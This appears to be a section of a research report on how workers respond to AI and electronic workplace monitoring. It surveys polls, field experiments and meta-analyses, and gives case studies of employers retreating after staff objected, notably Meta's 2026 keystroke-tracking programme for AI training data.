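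Nearly everyone supports disclosure when the question involves no trade-off. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, published a poll of 1,588 people in 2026 (sample size from Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA*). According to the AFL-CIO's release, *New Polling*, 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring their work. Only 7% of those in work said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor them, and 70% said it had not.

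The 70% figure does not show how many workers face secret AI monitoring, since an employer that doesn't use AI in this way has nothing to disclose. The 94% should also be treated with caution, because few people would say that workers shouldn't be informed, and the federation was using the poll to promote its own AI programme. Hertel-Fernandez asked a harder question in 2024. He described a law that would require disclosure and let workers correct the data, then gave arguments for and against it, including the cost to employers. Of the workers surveyed, 53% supported the law, 15% opposed it and about a third were neutral or unsure.

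Voicing an opinion at work is also much riskier than holding one. In California, 24% of workers feared losing their job if they worked too slowly or took a break. This rose to 42% among people who couldn't keep their current job for as long as they wanted, compared with 17% of those in permanent, full-time day jobs. The difference supports what the German call-centre agents said about short contracts.

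### Nearly 3,000 call-centre agents

The largest survey of call-centre agents on AI, run by Cornell and McMaster universities with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reached nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members in 2023. The union's secretary-treasurer, Salaam, told US senators in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* that a majority said automated feedback tools worsened their stress. Similar shares said these tools didn't make the work fairer, easier or more interesting. Greater use of AI tools was associated with faster work, more monitoring and discipline, and lower job satisfaction.

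Agents didn't object to all AI. Tools that helped them find product information or supported their training improved their job satisfaction, as CWA acknowledges in its summary. NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing* later quoted a union witness as saying that nearly 3,000 members "reported AI tools negatively impact their job quality". This statement omits the distinction between tools and counts everyone surveyed as having complained.

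The survey is good evidence about what unionised agents think of automated feedback, though non-union agents may have worse experiences of it or mind it less. Neither Salaam nor the union's summary gives any figure for evasion or refusal. A successor survey stayed open until 29 May 2026, according to RA Union (2026), the website of a CWA local, and no findings appear to be public yet. Recruitment could bias surveys of this kind. CWA's *Activist Alert! Help Fight AI* invited telecommunications workers to take a survey run by the same two universities, and its title is likely to attract people who already want to fight AI.

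### Threats to quit

In surveys, many workers say they would consider quitting over monitoring. In the 2021 survey that Malwarebytes reported, 54% said they would be likely to leave if their employer introduced surveillance. On ExpressVPN's US page, one headline is that one in six workers would quit, and another is that half would consider it. Both are based on the same question: 17% said they would be "very likely" to resign, and another 32% said they would consider it.

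Respondents don't have to act on these answers. In ExpressVPN's British survey, more than half of employees said they would quit if their employer surveilled them, while 85% of employers said they already monitored staff online. If both figures were accurate and employees acted on their answers, a large part of the British workforce would already have resigned.

Job-hunting is a better measure because people are already doing it. Software Finder found that 36% of tracked employees were looking for a new job, compared with 18% of untracked ones. Only about 130 people in the survey were tracked, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Tracking may not be the cause, though, since tech staff were the most likely to be tracked and may change jobs more readily. Still, a quarter of the 1,000 managers surveyed by 15Five, which sells performance-management software, said monitoring had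 led employees to seek other jobs, according to HR Dive.

Workers also weigh tracking against other things they dislike. In ExpressVPN's US survey, over 42% said they would rather stay fully remote with monitoring than go back to the office full-time.

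## Experiments on how people react to being monitored or scored

Surveys find that tracked workers are more likely than others to be looking for a new job, but tracked jobs may be worse in other ways too. An experiment can separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of the job itself, because the experimenter chooses which workers to monitor, how closely, or what to tell them about it. If the groups are otherwise alike, the monitoring probably caused any difference in how they behave.

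### Fundraisers who got away with false pledges

In June 1994 an American company that raised money by phone for non-profit organisations began secretly varying how many of its callers' false claims it caught. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analysed the results in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*. Callers earned a bonus for exceeding a pledge target, and the company paid it before donations arrived, so a caller could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made. To deter this, head office phoned back a share of the supposed donors, told callers and their supervisors each week what it had found, and deducted the bad pledges from the callers' incentive pay. Only callers with an unusually large number of suspicious pledges risked dismissal.

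Checking a pledge cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to check as few as possible. At four of its 16 sites, the company raised the share of pledges it checked from 10% to 25%, but reported only some of the results. To callers at these sites, the company appeared to check 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of pledges, while it kept a more accurate count of the false ones. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. A pledge counted as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the supposed donor denied pledging or had only wanted information.

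The callers could only notice the change at the end of the first week, when fewer deductions appeared. The table covers the 156 callers at these sites who had filled in a survey just before.

| Checks callers could see | Callers | Suspicious pledges found, week 1 | Suspicious pledges found, week 2 | Callers whose number rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 (41%) |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 (10%) |
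| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 (22%) |
| 10% (no change) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 (33%) |

Where the visible checks stopped altogether, the number of suspicious pledges rose the following week for 16 of 39 callers. It also rose for nine of the 27 callers at the site where nothing had changed, so some of the 16 increases may be noise in weekly numbers for a few dozen people, not a response to the end of the checks.

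How callers behaved after getting away with a suspicious pledge provides better evidence. Each suspicious pledge that the company found but didn't report in the first week was associated with about 1.27 more in the second. Part of this is probably because habitual cheats would have high numbers in both weeks. But Nagin and colleagues still found an increase of 0.68 when they compared callers with themselves over the whole experiment and used the assigned checking rates to isolate the effect. Pledges that donors made and then cancelled, which are bad luck and not cheating, fell from 40 to 27 at the site with no visible checks.

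Site-level figures are consistent with this. The ratio of suspicious to genuine pledges averaged only about 2% across all sites, but with no visible checks it was about three percentage points higher than when callers saw checks on 25% of pledges. It exceeded that baseline by 0.6 points when callers saw checks on 2% of pledges and by 1.9 points when they saw checks on 5%. Cheating therefore did not fall steadily as checks increased, and the clearest difference was between some checking and none.

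Most callers hardly cheated. The median caller had almost no suspicious pledges in a typical week, while a caller at the 95th percentile had about three to ten.

The evasion condition assumes that workers roughly know their chance of being caught, and Nagin and colleagues worked out how these callers could have learned it so fast. A caller who invented four pledges a week under 10% checks would have about a one-in-four chance of a week without deductions, so she could infer little from one clean week. The chance that three such callers would all have a clean week is only 1.6%, so if they compared notes after one, they would rightly suspect that the checks had become rarer. A remote worker who knows none of her colleagues can't compare notes in this way.

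Callers who expected to struggle to find another job added 1.31 suspicious pledges for each one they got away with, compared with 0.73 for other callers. The condition predicts the opposite, that these callers would be more cautious because they had more to lose. Nagin and colleagues suggest that poor impulse control might both damage people's job prospects and lead them to cheat, but they call this highly speculative.

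As expected, callers with a relatively low opinion of the company added more suspicious pledges for each one they got away with (1.60) than callers with a higher opinion did (0.89). Fair treatment may make people more honest, though honest people may also think better of their employer.

The company randomly assigned the visible checking rates to the four sites, but callers had chosen where to work. They had also known from the start that the company would check their pledges, so the experiment tests what happens when familiar checks become rarer, not how people react when an employer installs a tracker.

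### Monitored people who cheated more

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey doesn't show that monitoring caused this behaviour, since employers may install it where staff already break rules. So the researchers asked another 200 US employees to complete a series of tasks, told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told they would be monitored cheated more.

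Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a loss of agency. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. The researchers tested this by varying how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they were promised.

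Their article, written for managers, gives no cheating rates, so the effect could be large or small. It also leaves out whether the surveillance could have exposed the cheating and what the penalty would have been. Unlike a fundraiser with too many false pledges, participants were not risking their jobs. Mellor (2022) reported the work in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, under a headline about slacking, slowing down and stealing, but all three behaviours come from the survey rather than the experiment.

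A slightly simplified version of Nagin and colleagues' model can accommodate both results. A caller who invents a pledge earns a bonus b unless the company checks it, which it does with probability m. Against this she sets J, what she expects to lose through a higher risk of dismissal, and k, her discomfort at cheating. She cheats when

(1 − m)b > J + k

Closer checks raise m and J, which discourages cheating. But if they also make a worker feel distrusted, or less responsible for her own conduct, they lower k.

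Suppose the bonus is £5 a pledge, the company checks 10% of pledges, J is £1 and k is £4. Inventing a pledge would bring the worker £4.50 on average and cost her £5, so she stays honest. If the company doubles its checks, the gain falls to £4 and J rises to £2. With k still at £4, the cost is £6 and she has even less reason to cheat. But if she resents the checks so much that k drops to £1.50, the cost is only £3.50, and she starts inventing pledges.

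The checks don't make other misconduct, such as adding ten minutes to lunch, any riskier. Only k changes for such acts, so a fall in k can only make long lunches more likely. Most of the apparent conflict probably arises because monitoring can deter the act it detects and punishes while making people more willing to break other rules.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a similar pattern from a field experiment. Monitoring improved the quality of people's work only when the incentives were harsh, but it made them substantially less punctual regardless of the incentives. The paper interprets the lateness as retaliation for being distrusted. Monitoring did not affect theft, and 10% of participants stole something. This is a reason to doubt that the extra stealing in Thiel and colleagues' survey was a response to monitoring.

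The airport screeners who took longer breaks when they felt watched also fit this account. A remote worker who stops answering messages after 6 p.m. because her employer has started counting her keystrokes might fit it too, although that wouldn't be misconduct.

*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* examines more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 workers in a call-centre field experiment. Paying workers according to how they compared with colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but they also cheated considerably and sabotaged one another. The experiment varied pay, not monitoring, but it is a warning for employers who use AI call scores to rank agents, because a worker can rise in a ranking by making a colleague look worse.

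Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct*, ran an experiment with gig workers in which they could observe misconduct directly. Their evidence supports telling workers about the organisation's values as another way to reduce misconduct, besides more detection.

### A person or an algorithm

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people resist monitoring more when an algorithm does it. In two of their four studies, people recruited at a US university met on Zoom and spent three minutes in groups thinking of themes for an amusement park. Some had been told that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that AI was. All of them then received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. Afterwards, each person had five minutes alone to think of attractions for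 the park.

The supposed AI was a Zoom account that the researchers created and called "AI Technology Feed". The studies therefore test how people react to being told that AI is judging them, not how well any AI judges.

| Study and measure | Told that AI was monitoring | Told that a person was monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2 (157 people): criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Study 2: average number of ideas when alone | 6.07 | 8.37 |
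| Study 3 (117 people): criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| Study 3: average number of ideas when alone | 6.18 | 7.74 |

In Study 2, the assistant left the Zoom room and came back to deliver the message aloud, whereas the AI account stayed throughout and sent text. Study 3 removed these differences by using a silent account and a written message in both groups. The gaps between the groups shrank but didn't disappear. Only seven of 60 people (11.7%) criticised the AI in Study 3, but the gap in ideas was still moderate, at 0.43 standard deviations.

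Schlund and Zitek count both the criticism and the lower number of ideas as resistance. The criticism clearly is, but participants may have thought of fewer ideas because they were flustered. One complained that the AI made the task "more stressful and less creative". People monitored by the supposed AI felt less autonomy, which statistically accounted for their criticism but not for their poorer performance. If they had been holding back ideas to regain control, one would expect their lower sense of autonomy to account for both. Every participant was monitored, so the studies can't show whether monitoring by a person helped or hurt.

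The other two studies measured what people wanted or intended to do. In Study 1, 107 people recruited online recalled one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. They rated how much they had wanted to criticise the monitoring, game it, avoid it or find an organisation without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.54 for AI and 2.93 for a person. The AI average is still below the midpoint of 4, so the average participant leaned slightly against resisting it.

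Study 4 asked 814 people online to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. The company did this either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their development. They rated their intention to quit from 1 to 7:

| Purpose of the analysis | Algorithm | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Developmental feedback | 4.34 | 4.55 |

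When the purpose was evaluation, intention to quit differed by 0.28 between the algorithm and human conditions, which was not quite statistically significant. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to feedback lowered intention to quit by 0.86, about three times that difference. This supports Dencik and colleagues' argument that what an employer does with a system matters more than the technology. But participants knew the purpose only from what the company told them, and a real employer can describe a tool as coaching and later use its scores for discipline.

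In five other experiments, reported in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), participants accepted tracking more readily when technology alone did it than when humans did. Participants tracked only by technology worried less about negative judgement, and so felt freer. Raveendhran and Fast argue that people accept tracking more willingly when they experience it as information rather than control.

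Schlund and Zitek reconcile the two sets of results by pointing to the purpose of the monitoring. People may like private feedback from a machine because nobody else sees their mistakes, but dislike a machine that decides their bonus because it won't take their reasons into account. Study 4 supports this only weakly, since the slight preference for the algorithm when feedback was developmental could be due to chance. The distinction often doesn't hold in call centres, because the same score can go to the agent as coaching and to her supervisor as an evaluation. The agent is then scored by a machine that handles context poorly and is also judged by a person.

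*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) argues that workers' decisions to comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it depend partly on "decontextualization", the separation of their behaviour from its circumstances. The paper uses three rounds of surveys of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. These surveys are better evidence about real workers than experiments with imagined jobs, but weaker evidence of cause.

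### Telling workers that the feedback came from AI

In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) analysed data from an experiment at a large financial company in Asia, which they call Omega Corp. For a month, 265 newly hired loan collectors received feedback from either AI or managers. The experiment also varied what the company told them about the source of the feedback. Each collector phoned 100 overdue borrowers a day. The AI system or an experienced manager reviewed five of those calls and listed the collector's mistakes, with suggestions for what to say instead. The company then emailed this feedback to the collector.

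The company randomly chose both who produced the feedback and who the email said had produced it, so it misled 135 of the 265 collectors about this. The table shows the average amount each person collected per day, in local currency.

| Who produced the feedback | Email named AI | Email named a manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

On average, collectors who got AI feedback brought in 12.9% more than those who got a manager's feedback, regardless of which source the email named. Collectors who believed the feedback came from AI brought in 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. An employer who replaced managers' feedback with AI feedback and told collectors so would raise the amount collected from 10,489 to 11,212, a gain of 6.9%, compared with 13.3% if the employer told them the feedback came from a manager.

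The AI's emails listed more than twice as many mistakes as the managers' emails and offered more suggestions for correcting each. The AI used technology much older than today's language models, and the company restricted it to the same five calls a day that a manager could review.

In a survey afterwards, collectors who had been told about the AI trusted the feedback less and were more afraid of being replaced. They also corrected fewer of their mistakes. This looks more like ignoring advice than deliberately holding back effort. Everyone had to make 100 calls a day, so nobody could slow down by making fewer, but Tong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone deliberately held back effort during the calls.

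Tong and colleagues describe both the distrust and the fear of being replaced as psychological bias, since the AI's feedback was better and Omega used it to help staff, not replace them. That description fits the distrust better than the fear, because they cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering AI to replace human agents, and the collectors had just learned that AI was doing a quality manager's work.

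The drop appeared only among collectors who had worked there for about three months or less. Tong and colleagues suggest that companies give AI feedback to veterans and have managers coach the newcomers. But the longest-serving collector had worked there for seven months, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have spent years in a job.

The experiment also complicates Schlund and Zitek's finding about purpose. In their imagined sales job, algorithmic monitoring for development didn't make people more eager to quit than human monitoring did. Omega also used its feedback for training, and its human resources department kept the decisions about promotion and dismissal, but telling collectors about the AI still lowered their performance. The collectors were on probation and may have assumed that any record of their mistakes could count against them.

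The results are also remarkably precise for an experiment on 265 people who phoned debtors. The estimated effect of AI feedback was almost 37 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. It would be worth repeating the experiment at another company before relying on the exact percentages.

Tong and colleagues recommend that companies explain what the AI is for, even though these results could give employers a reason to hide it. They also note that workers have a right to know when machines monitor them. Hiding the AI might not work for long anyway. In the experiment, the deception had to last only a month, and Omega forbade collectors to discuss their feedback with colleagues. The fundraisers' experience suggests that workers who can talk to each other may soon discover what their employer hasn't told them.

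### Averages across many studies

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, meaning it combines the results of many studies. It expresses 233 results from 70 independent samples as correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Average correlation with electronic monitoring |
| --- | --- |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
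| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking or wasting resources | 0.09 |

These relationships are small. Suppose an employer monitors half of a large workforce, then divides all the workers into a better-behaved half and a worse-behaved half. A correlation of 0.09 would put about 54.5% of the monitored workers in the worse-behaved half, compared with 45.5% of the unmonitored workers. That difference could matter to a large company, but it would barely help predict what any one person will do.

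Siegel and colleagues expected monitoring to improve performance, as an earlier meta-analysis had found. Their near-zero average could mean that monitoring has no effect, or that it helps in some places and does harm in others. The experiments make the second explanation more likely. *The Invisible Eye?* also found better call quality when employers assessed workers more often, although it wasn't an experiment. Those employers were assessing quality, so the finding doesn't show that everything else improved too.

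The way employers monitor workers seems to affect morale. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen monitoring's effects on satisfaction and stress, which fits the British call-centre workers who disliked targets more than being monitored. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that employers who monitor more transparently and less invasively can expect more positive attitudes. This finding needn't conflict with the drop in performance at Omega, because every collector there knew their calls were being reviewed, and the experiment changed only who or what they believed was reviewing them.

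Much of this research took place outside real jobs. Siegel and colleagues mention an experiment in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They found that laboratory studies probably understate how strongly monitoring is related to satisfaction, stress and performance at work. Field studies have their own bias, because so many of them took place in call centres, where the work is unusually standardised. The main experiments on monitoring and AI feedback differ in the same way:

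| Experiment | Who took part | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nagin and colleagues | Fundraisers in their own jobs | Behaviour: suspicious pledges |
| Tong and colleagues | Loan collectors in their own jobs | Behaviour: money collected |
| Thiel and colleagues | Employees doing tasks for researchers | Behaviour: cheating |
| Schlund and Zitek, Studies 2 and 3 | People recruited at a university | Behaviour: criticism and number of ideas |
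| Schlund and Zitek, Study 1 | People online, recalling past monitoring | Wish to resist |
| Schlund and Zitek, Study 4 | People online, imagining a job | Intention to quit |

Stated intentions deserve the least weight. People who imagined an algorithm evaluating their sales calls rated their wish to quit at an average of 5.20 out of 7. At Omega, none of the 265 collectors left during the month of the experiment. At the Irish sales centre's turnover rate of 8% a month, about 21 would have left. A month is short, and new recruits may have needed the money, but people imagining a job lose no income by saying they would quit.

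## Companies that changed course after staff objected

In April 2026, Meta began recording how its American employees used their laptops. It stopped two months later, after a petition, a flyer campaign and a security failure that left the recordings open to the whole company. Few employers have backed down so publicly over activity tracking, but because the security failure also preceded the decision, it is hard to say how much the staff's objections influenced it.

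### The launch in April

Meta told its US staff in internal memos about tracking software for a programme it called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). The software would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Internal material showed MCI collecting data from more than 200 applications and websites, and it could also capture emails, chats, browsing history and anything employees copied to the clipboard, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

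Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It said it would not use the data in performance reviews. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes leaked audio of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, repeating this at a company meeting. By Meta's account, MCI produced no activity score, so the contracts officer from the earlier example would have had no threshold to miss. A mouse mover would not have helped her and would have spoiled some of the training data.

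Meta had a sensible reason for wanting the recordings. Its announcement said that AI models were good at coding but still lacked some basic computer habits, such as choosing from dropdown menus, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Written text seldom shows where people click, so a company building agents needs another source of such examples. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Zuckerberg said Meta's staff were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce the data.

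That supports recording employees instead of contractors, but not recording employees who object. Meta could have asked for volunteers and would probably have found some, though it would have collected less data, perhaps from an unrepresentative group. One employee quoted in the BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears* said many technical staff were open to improving the models, and that people were angry because the tracking "was forced on us".

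Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes internal discussions in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered questions from staff. Employees worried that the tool could observe them on Gmail, and he suggested that they might avoid checking personal email on a work computer. He said the project had completed a privacy review. When someone asked about opting out, he wrote, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

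According to Platformer, privacy law and worker protections in Europe kept Meta from installing the tool on its employees' computers there. But HR Grapevine (2026) reports that Meta told non-US staff when the tool might capture their messages to American colleagues.

### Ignored prompts, flyers and a petition

Some Meta employees repeatedly ignored the software's consent prompt, while others found ways to disable the software through the device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*. These were escapes, the lowest of the four grades of success. Ignoring a prompt is a fairly safe way to refuse because it could be an oversight, as could occasionally leaving a webcam off. Nobody has reported how many people did this or how long it worked. Meta owns the laptops, so it could presumably have closed the loopholes.

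The protest became visible on Tuesday 12 May, when employees at several US offices found flyers in meeting rooms, at vending machines and in toilets, The Next Web (2026) reports. The flyers called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urged people to sign an online petition. Meanwhile, workers in Britain had begun a campaign to unionise.

According to Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program*, both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects US workers who organise to improve their conditions. Citing it probably helped recruitment, since the law makes it more awkward for an employer to punish open protesters.

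*Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that Meta not collect the data at all. According to the petition, employees had asked which privacy reviews the company had carried out and received no completed ones. That is hard to reconcile with Bosworth's answer, unless Meta had completed a review and declined to share it. The petition also warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". An engineer objected more broadly in an internal post, writing that they did not want to live in a world that exploits people for their training data. Futurism reports that nearly 20,000 coworkers saw the post.

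More than 1,000 people had signed the petition by the week in May when Meta began a round of layoffs, according to Common Dreams. Later counts range from 1,500 to nearly 2,000. Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, which implies some 80,000 employees. A total of 1,800 signatures would be about 2% of them, though a larger share of the American staff whom Meta was tracking. The count may understate the opposition, because signing a protest against your employer takes courage when it is dismissing one person in ten.

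### The half-hour pause in June

In June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, told staff in a memo that they could now pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time, after which it would resume automatically. Employees could apply for a full exemption if they regularly handled sensitive information, worked remotely with limited bandwidth, or couldn't easily keep a laptop plugged in. The software had been draining laptops and using up home internet data, and Meta also promised to reduce the load on batteries.

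Bosworth had said there was no opt-out, so the pause was a real concession, but it dealt with only some of the complaints. An employee could now pause the tracking to book a doctor's appointment in private, though she could already have used her own phone. The pause did almost nothing for employees who objected to training software that might replace them, because Meta wanted to record their ordinary work. One employee told the BBC that the offer was "an attempt at damage control". Business Standard reports that opponents continued to demand that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever".

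Meta also said in the memo that it would protect privacy by summarising activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that strict controls allowed only a few engineers to see the raw data.

### The leak and the suspension

On 18 June Meta found that a flaw had exposed data from the programme to all its employees, and its first fix failed, according to Outlook Business (2026). An employee filed a high-priority incident report. On 22 June the company said in a security notice that the exposed data sat in 45,000 tables of its internal database. Documents seen by WIRED listed private conversations, performance data and the full text of prompts. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) describes the incident as a permissions problem, and no outsider had broken in.

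Meta announced the same day that it was pausing MCI while it investigated, and said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Some staff could still see MCI running after the announcement, according to TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*. The petitioners had been right about the risk, and Bosworth conceded in an internal post that Meta had not built the programme to the standards in its own privacy review.

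Two months later the programme was still suspended, according to a Business Insider report that Business Standard relayed in mid-September. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company had not said how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it had trained any model on that data.

### How much the protest achieved

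The protest clearly led to the pause button and the wider exemptions. Kasriel wrote in the memo, "we have heard your concerns", and no leak had yet occurred that could explain the change.

The security failure explains when Meta suspended the programme, and it is the only reason the company gave. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, also attributes the suspension to the leak. Without the leak, MCI would probably have kept running through the summer with the half-hour pause Meta had offered only weeks earlier. The company had shown no sign of going further.

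Still, the leak might not have stopped the programme if nobody had been angry about it. Meta tried to patch the flaw when it first found it, and announced the pause only four days later. By around that time, employees told WIRED, the company had already marked the incident as closed. If engineers had fixed the permissions, Meta could have gone on recording while it investigated. But a well-known petition against the programme, and staff posts saying the leak had proved them right, would have made carrying on much harder to defend. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and nobody outside Meta's management knows how they weighed the staff's opposition.

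The protest also seems to explain Meta's promise to make participation optional better than the permissions error does. Meta could have fixed the error without asking for consent, and staff had complained about the lack of consent from the start. Meta's lawyers may also have wanted the change.

By the grades set out earlier, the June changes were a concession, and the suspension counts as a withdrawal for as long as it lasts. The promise about the future is another concession, but no contract or official order prevents Meta from taking it back and switching the tool on again. The power resources approach would predict roughly this outcome. Meta's engineers have scarce skills, which gives them more leverage than most tracked workers, but the company was cutting thousands of jobs and its American staff had no union agreement to enforce.

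### The lawsuit over layoffs

Meta had said it didn't use the data to judge performance, but on 13 July, 26 employees sued the company over the layoffs. They allege that it used keystroke and activity-monitoring data, counts of employees' AI use, and algorithmic performance rankings to help choose whom to lay off, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026). They say this method singled out people on medical or family leave, who can't build up such scores.

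The keystroke data may not have come from MCI. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* notes that Meta says it has monitored activity on company machines in some form for years, and MCI had been running for only about a month when the layoffs began. Tilo (2026), in *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, reports that Meta responded to the suit by saying its workforce decisions are "made by people". That doesn't settle the matter, because a person can consult a score when making a decision. The allegation is unproven, but it shows why a statement of purpose might not reassure employees, who can't see who else uses the data.

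### Four earlier cases

In January 2016, journalists at the Telegraph in London arrived on a Monday to find small boxes under their desks. They looked up the brand name and learned that the devices detected whether anyone was sitting there. BuzzFeed News published the story that day. Management said the sensors would help it save energy, and the National Union of Journalists objected to surveillance in the newsroom. The company removed the sensors the same day. They recorded presence and not computer activity, but the case is a useful benchmark because the company withdrew them so quickly and completely. The staff had the unusual advantages of a union and professional experience in finding information and making it public.

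In February 2020, Barclays scaled back its monitoring of staff within days of a complaint. The bank had been testing software at its London headquarters that timed how long employees were active at their computers and told them when they had spent too little time "in the zone". A member of staff complained to the newspaper City A.M. about the stress this caused. Barclays said that it had meant the trial partly to tackle overwork and that it had listened to feedback. News outlets reported that the bank had scrapped the system, but Barclays described only a change to stop managers from seeing figures for individuals. If so, the concession was still valuable, because a manager can't discipline a particular person using an average for the department.

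Microsoft made Productivity Score, part of its Microsoft 365 office programs, for other employers, and it was responding to critics of the software rather than objections from its own staff. In November 2020 Wolfie Christl, whose study of Genesys appeared earlier, pointed out that the tool let managers see figures for named employees, such as how many days they had sent email or used chat. On 1 December Microsoft said it would remove the names and show these measures only for the whole organisation.

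When a vendor changes its product, the change also reaches workers whose own employers never heard a complaint, which no petition inside one company can do. But this change covered only one product. Microsoft Teams still gave administrators figures on named employees when Privacy International investigated it two years later.

Plans by the outsourcing company Teleperformance to monitor staff at home had different outcomes in different countries. In March 2021 the Guardian reported that the company planned to use webcams and software to check home-based agents for breaches of work rules, such as using a phone or leaving the desk. The company said it would not run these scans on its British staff. In August 2021 NBC News reported that agents in Colombia had to consider a contract addendum allowing cameras in their homes. One woman who worked from her bedroom signed because she feared losing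 her job. Her supervisor had told her she would be moved off her client's account if she refused. In Albania, workers complained to the data protection authority, which ruled that the company could not monitor them at home by webcam.

In December 2022 Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions. The agreement commits the company to respect workers' right to form unions and bargain, and includes provisions on health and safety. Agents can use those rights to negotiate limits on cameras, but only where they have organised, so most would have to organise first.

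| Case | Result | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telegraph, 2016 | The company removed the sensors | Withdrawal |
| Barclays, 2020 | Managers could no longer see individual figures | Concession |
| Microsoft, 2020 | The vendor removed names from one product | Concession |
| Teleperformance, UK, 2021 | The company ruled out webcam scans | Concession |
| Teleperformance, Colombia, 2021 | An agent signed under pressure | None |
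| Teleperformance, Albania | The regulator barred webcam monitoring at home | Enforceable rule |
| Meta, June 2026 | Staff got half-hour pauses and wider exemptions | Concession |
| Meta, from 22 June 2026 | The company suspended the programme | Withdrawal, possibly temporary |

The Colombian agent and the Albanian agents worked for the same company and faced the same kind of camera. The Albanians had an official body that could order the company to stop, while the Colombian agent negotiated alone with a supervisor who could reassign her.

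### What makes an opt-out usable

An employer can offer an opt-out that hardly anyone can use. If Meta allowed unlimited half-hour pauses, an employee who wanted to avoid tracking for an eight-hour day would have had to press the button 16 times, and the tool would have started recording again whenever she was late. A pause that lasted until she turned the tracker back on would have worked much better, but Meta would have collected far less data.

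The full exemption lasted longer, but an engineer with fast home internet, a power socket and ordinary documents had no obvious grounds for one, however strongly she objected. The Next Web reported that the memo also did not set out how Meta would decide on requests. Requiring approval also deters people, because an employee has to tell the company that she doesn't want to be recorded.

Being noticed using the pause is more frightening during layoffs. Suppose an employee has a 10% chance of losing her job and believes that using the pause would raise it to 11%. If dismissal would cost her $40,000, the extra percentage point is an expected loss of $400, which is a lot to give up for some privacy at work. Even if Meta has never penalised anyone for using the pause, suspecting that it might is enough to discourage her, and a company that is cutting a tenth of its staff can't easily persuade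 her otherwise.

Opting out, like open refusal, becomes less risky as more people do it, because a gap in one person's data no longer stands out. An employer could also reduce the risk by keeping managers from seeing who has opted out.

Call-centre agents have even less freedom to avoid tracking. Teleperformance's webcam system included a "break mode" that required agents to give a reason for leaving their desks, such as getting water, and so created a record of every absence. Upwork's freelancers can decline the tracker without giving a reason, but they lose the payment guarantee.

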